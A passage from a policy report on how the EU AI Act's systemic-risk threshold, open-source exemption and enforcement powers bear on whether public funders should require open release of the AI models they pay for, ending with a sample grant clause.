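The decision to release therefore matters most. A signatory may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable with a safety margin, and it must test whether its safeguards survive attempts to remove them by fine-tuning. Training a model to refuse requests may well fail such a test. Removing dangerous material from the training data, another safeguard that the Code lists, should hold up better because it leaves less knowledge for an attacker to recover. The Code also suggests staged access, in which the developer holds back the weights at first and offers the model through its own service. A condition that requires open release by a fixed deadline could conflict with staged access, or with a finding that the risk is unacceptable.

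### The dispute over the threshold

The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Safety and Security chapter thought the 10^25 FLOP threshold was becoming outdated when they finished in July 2025. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. In their statement accompanying the AI Office's Code, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years, compared with a handful when the Act passed. They asked the Commission to update it, give providers a quick way to contest it and consider measures other than compute.

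France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without reopening the whole law, and promised to brief member states on its plans that September. In February 2026 it listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year but gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note reported in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026).

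By April the Commission had still not committed to updating the compute threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. This most recent estimate is a forecast, not an official count.

The critics are right that 10^25 FLOP no longer identifies the most advanced models. If Sacks's figure is correct, those models use about 100 times as much compute. He was objecting to a proposed American cutoff at the same level, which he thought would burden smaller developers. His objection applies equally in Europe. But better training methods let developers get more from each FLOP, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP today can be more dangerous than one trained with the same amount in 2023. A higher threshold would work best if the Commission also became more willing to designate models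 below it.

The choice of threshold directly affects public funders. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, EUROPA's share of EuroHPC could not push its model above it, and a release under a suitable licence would normally qualify for the open-source exemption. Heavy use of a private cluster could still make the model exceed the threshold.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand information, test models itself and order a provider to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider for refusing an information request even if the model turns out to comply with the Act (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

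The first formal requests went out on 24 August. More than 30 companies received requests, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. Systemic-risk providers received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish site TIC's en la Web, reports that one set of questions covered safety, while the other covered copyright and transparency and focused on providers that had stayed out of voluntary talks or published no training summary. An open-source licence would not excuse a provider from the second set, because exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary.

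Security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic have since drawn much of the attention. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The AI Office found the information both companies had volunteered insufficient and asked for more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents.

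A recall would be much less effective against an open model, since copies that people had already downloaded would stay in circulation.

The AI Office also has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Code's chairs had called for 100 in the AI safety unit alone. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers complained that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, including their compute. Declared compute should be easier to check for publicly funded models, because the supercomputing centre has its own records of how many chips a project used and for how long.

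## Arguments for and against making open release a condition of public funding

The Act lets funders decide whether to require open release. Supporters and critics of such a condition both use the Act in their arguments, although supporters care more about Europe's dependence on foreign companies and critics care more about misuse.

### Who wants a condition

The strongest support for requiring open release comes from campaigners for open technology. In *European Public AI*, a policy brief for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, Tarkowski and Sieker (2026) treat open-source development as non-negotiable for the Frontier AI Initiative, the Commission's plan for advanced European models. A summary by Tarkowski's think tank, Open Future, *European Public AI Policy Brief* (2026), asks for a family of public models that are "permanently open-source". The foundation fears that public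 computers and models will mainly serve proprietary products controlled elsewhere, so that Europe pays for infrastructure that others control.

In *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026), Mitchell Baker, who co-founded the Mozilla project behind the Firefox browser, proposes denying public money to any AI model project that does not meet the Open Source AI Definition. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which approves open-source software licences, wrote that definition.

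The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), a charity, has campaigned since 2017 under the slogan "Public Money? Public Code!". Its original demand concerns software that governments pay for and use. *Artificial Intelligence and Free Software* (Sander and Ceballos, 2022), written for the FSFE, extended the idea to "Public Research? Public AI!", which would require public research and educational institutions to publish the source code of AI systems they invent, use or buy. That rule would cover Charles University but not a company like Domyn.

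The Commission has only partly adopted the slogan "public money, public code". Its Open Source Strategy of June 2026 is not binding, as the FSFE noted in *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026), and the pledge applies when governments procure software development, according to the OSI. In the annex to *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026), the Commission promises only to track how many relevant funding calls include open source or open models in their scope.

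Some AI companies want public support for open models without a general obligation to release publicly funded models. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs signed *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty* (2025), an open letter from Mozilla, Open Future and dozens of other organisations to the leaders of France, Germany and the Commission. The letter calls for dedicated funding and reserved supercomputer time for open-source AI, but not for a requirement that every recipient of public money release its model.

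### What the Act adds to the case for a condition

Recital 102 of the AI Act praises open models, but only to explain why developers who choose open release have less paperwork. Supporters of making open release a funding condition can quote that praise, though a government could fund open models, closed models or both without contradicting the recital.

An open licence would achieve only part of what the Bertelsmann Stiftung wants, because any licence that the Act counts as open source also benefits American cloud companies that sell proprietary products. Baker recognises this problem, noting that Android and Amazon's early servers relied on Linux, yet users still ended up with proprietary services.

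Requiring open release guarantees that European companies and governments can run and adapt the model themselves. In June 2026 the US government suspended access to Anthropic's most capable models for several weeks. It could not have suspended access to open models already running on European computers. This is a good reason to fund open models, but it doesn't depend on the AI Act, and it may not require every funded model to be open. A white paper from the Bertelsmann Stiftung (2025) set a goal of at least one fully open-source model nearly as capable as the best proprietary systems.

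Easier compliance is a weaker argument for the condition. A university that releases its model under a suitable licence does not have to write two documents or, if it is British, pay for an EU representative. The saving grows with the number of models. In its 2025 *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, the AI Office proposed that providers write both documents separately for each distinct model, whereas one copyright policy can cover them all. But a university can get the same saving by choosing an open licence voluntarily, and a funder that asks for equivalent documentation as a grant report would cancel most of it.

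Supporters have a stronger case for requiring the training data and code, which the Act lets open-source providers keep private but a funder can ask for. The OSI's definition requires the training code and a detailed account of the data and how the developer prepared it, though not the data itself. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which certifies open technology for public benefit, also requires all the data. Baker would use the OSI's definition as a minimum and give more money and computing time to projects that publish more. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge's "open weights and architecture" falls short of that minimum. Prelude probably exceeds it, since it was released with its code and most of its data.

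Requiring developers to publish all their training data would cause copyright and privacy problems. Baker accepts that visible data attracts lawsuits, but objects to a system that rewards developers for hiding it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, warns that publishing data and code along with weights gives attackers more to work with. The think tank's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* adds that the specialised data needed to make a model dangerous may be easier to control than the model. A sensible condition would therefore require the code and a full description of the data, and require the data itself only where publication is lawful and safe.

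### Promising release before the risk assessment

Legislators excluded systemic-risk models from the open-source exemption, which suggests that they did not think an open licence was enough to make a powerful model safe. Özcan and colleagues want developers to demonstrate that a model is safe before releasing it openly, with stricter tests for more capable models. Their think tank also opposes blanket requirements to buy open-source AI.

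A blanket release condition commits the developer to releasing a model before either it or the funder knows what the model will be able to do, because they sign the grant before training. If the developer later finds the risk of release unacceptable, it must break either its grant terms or its safety commitments. It could lose the grant by admitting the risk, so it has a financial reason to judge the model safe.

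However, the Act does not support a general rule against open release. It regulates the release of systemic-risk models and withdraws their relief from paperwork, but it does not require providers to keep the weights private. A funder can solve the timing problem by suspending the release duty until the developer has completed the assessment.

Baker thinks policymakers too readily assume secrecy is safer. She cites the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which concluded in 2024 that the evidence of added risk did not justify restricting open weights. That finding is too old to settle the question, because models have since become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws.

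She also cites 2026 guidance from Britain's Government Digital Service, which advised public bodies to keep publishing code by default after the National Health Service made its code repositories private over fears of AI-assisted hacking. The comparison with AI models is imperfect. When someone finds a flaw in published code, its owner can fix it and users can install the update, but an attacker can keep using an old open-weight model even after its developer publishes a safer version.

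### Weights that nobody can recall

The main safety objection to open release is that it cannot be undone, and the Commission's recall power does not remove this objection. The Centre for Future Generations points out that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of models whose safety training users have removed. Other models have few safeguards to begin with. The safety non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on offensive hacking and on biology tasks that could help an attacker. The model refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

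The usual reply is that the added risk is small if comparable weights are already public. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, a June 2026 article in the security newsletter Risky Business, made this argument. It agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that governments can no longer restrict powerful hacking capabilities to benign users.

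The strength of this reply depends on the models people can already download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the scores of the leading open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* make similar comparisons.

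| Comparison | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | 93 days |
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo, the best American model | 177 days |
| General ability, May 2026 (Epoch AI) | Average for the best models since January | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
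| Cybersecurity, July 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |

These figures compare open models with closed ones, but a funder should mainly compare the model it is paying for with the best model that anyone can already download. If the funded model is weaker in every dangerous capability, releasing it adds little risk, however far ahead closed models are.

Prelude 9B clearly passes this test, and EUROPA's model probably will too. Its planned 500 billion parameters are less than a fifth of the 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Parameter counts are a rough guide to ability, but Europe's record also suggests that the model will pass. The Centre for Future Generations put Mistral, the leading European developer, 6 to 12 months behind the best American and Chinese systems.

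The lag between closed and open models matters more if a European project matches the best closed models, because publishing its weights would make those capabilities freely available about three months earlier than otherwise, and six or seven months earlier in cybersecurity. That could do real harm. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. While stronger models remain closed, defenders with access to them can use that time to find and repair flaws.

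The assessment also has to cover each dangerous capability separately. As Maier describes, Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights. A funder that compared only overall scores could wrongly conclude that a European model with the same score but stronger hacking ability added no risk.

How a funded model compares with other open models can also change between the grant and the release. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it then grew by a day each day because nobody published a better open model. Most of the best open models are Chinese, and Baker mentions a Reuters report that China may limit access to its models. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, a European model could become the most capable one available for download. The funder should therefore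 judge the added risk when the model is ready rather than when it signs the grant.

### Income for the recipient

Many smaller firms see compulsory open-source release as a threat to their business, according to the Centre for Future Generations. A firm can earn money from a partly open product through dual licensing, in which some users get it free and others pay. Baker cites MySQL, a database that was free to use in open-source applications but cost money in proprietary ones. An AI developer that licenses its model in a similar way will probably lose the Act's exemption.

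Losing the exemption is unlikely to determine whether a company chooses a fully open licence. If enough customers would buy a commercial licence, the income would easily cover the cost of producing two extra documents. A grant condition requiring a fully open licence would cost the company much more, because it would rule out selling commercial licences.

Such a company could still sell optional services and keep the exemption. Moonshot does this on a large scale, charging $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Customers who could download the weights can still pay for the convenience of a hosted model.

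This won't work for everyone, because larger companies can host the same model, often more cheaply than its developer. In Baker's account, a company built on MariaDB, the open successor to MySQL, struggled until a private equity firm bought it. The objection about lost income is therefore more serious for a start-up in SPRIND's competition, which may have little to sell except its model, than for Domyn, which has its own supercomputer and customers in regulated industries. Universities have the least to lose. If a start-up needs to keep its weights private, the funder could take a stake in the company instead of requiring open release. Tarkowski and Sieker mention public majority stakes in successful projects as one form of public control.

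### Intermediate designs

A funder could make models open by default and require a risk review for systemic-risk models. This is close to the tiered approach of Özcan and colleagues, except that they would set the tiers by demonstrated risk rather than by compute. The grant should refer to the Act's classification rather than a fixed number of FLOP, so that it stays current if the Commission raises the threshold. It should also let the funder order a review of a model that falls below the threshold but may be dangerous.

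Verified access would limit downloads to approved researchers, as UK Biobank does with medical data. Its main weakness is that a single leak makes the model public. Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted the weights publicly about a week later. Researchers could instead use the model on a secure server without receiving a copy, although this would restrict the experiments they could run. A provider that limits access to researchers also does not qualify for the open-source exemption.

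Delayed release resembles the staged access that the Code suggests. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before publishing the weights. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it completed safety work. At the current gap between open and closed models, a delay of about seven months would give other open models time to reach the cybersecurity level of today's best closed ones. Developers could also earn money during that time. But they could not use the exemption until the weights were public, so a university that sold early access would have to write the documents that immediate open release would have let it skip.

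Giving the weights only to public bodies would protect hospitals and ministries from losing access to a model they rely on, and the developer could still sell the model to everyone else. However, other European businesses would get no direct benefit, and each additional copy would make a leak more likely. The AI Act's open-source exemption would also not apply.

Funders could also reward openness without requiring it. The Centre for Future Generations suggests giving open projects priority access to public computing, and Baker would reserve a fixed share of that computing for them. Rewards would be more useful in a programme with many recipients, where some can keep their models closed, than for a prize with one winner.

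### One grant clause applied to two models

The following clause combines open release by default with a risk review and temporary hosted access:

> Within three months of completing training, the Recipient shall publish the model's weights, architecture, usage information and training code, with a full description of the training data, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model for any purpose. If the model has systemic risk under the AI Act, or the Funder has good reason to consider it dangerous, the Recipient shall withhold these materials until both the Recipient and an independent reviewer have assessed the risks of open release and found them acceptable. While it withholds them, the Recipient shall offer public bodies and approved researchers hosted access to the model where this is safe. The Funder shall not reduce the Award because the Recipient withholds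 a model on safety grounds.

Under this clause, the Belgian university could no longer restrict its 10-billion-parameter model to non-commercial use, and the open licence would qualify the model for the exemption. Only the funder would require the training code and the full description of the data.

Training a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for the Act to presume that the model has systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission before the main training run, so the funder would have months to appoint a reviewer.

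| | University model | 400-billion-parameter dense model |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation and information for downstream developers | Exempt | Required |
| Copyright policy and public training summary | Required | Required |
| EU representative, if the provider is British | Exempt | Required |
| Notification to the Commission | None | Required |
| Model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity | None | Required |
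| Release under the grant | Within three months | Only after the risk review |

A mixture-of-experts version of the larger model that used only 40 billion parameters per token would take 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Its provider would have the same duties as the university unless the Commission designated the model as posing systemic risk or the funder had reason to consider it dangerous.

If the dense model failed the review, its provider could still sell hosted access, as long as the provider met all the duties in the right-hand column and judged the hosted service safe. The public would have paid for a model it could not download, but hospitals, ministries and researchers could use it on the provider's servers.
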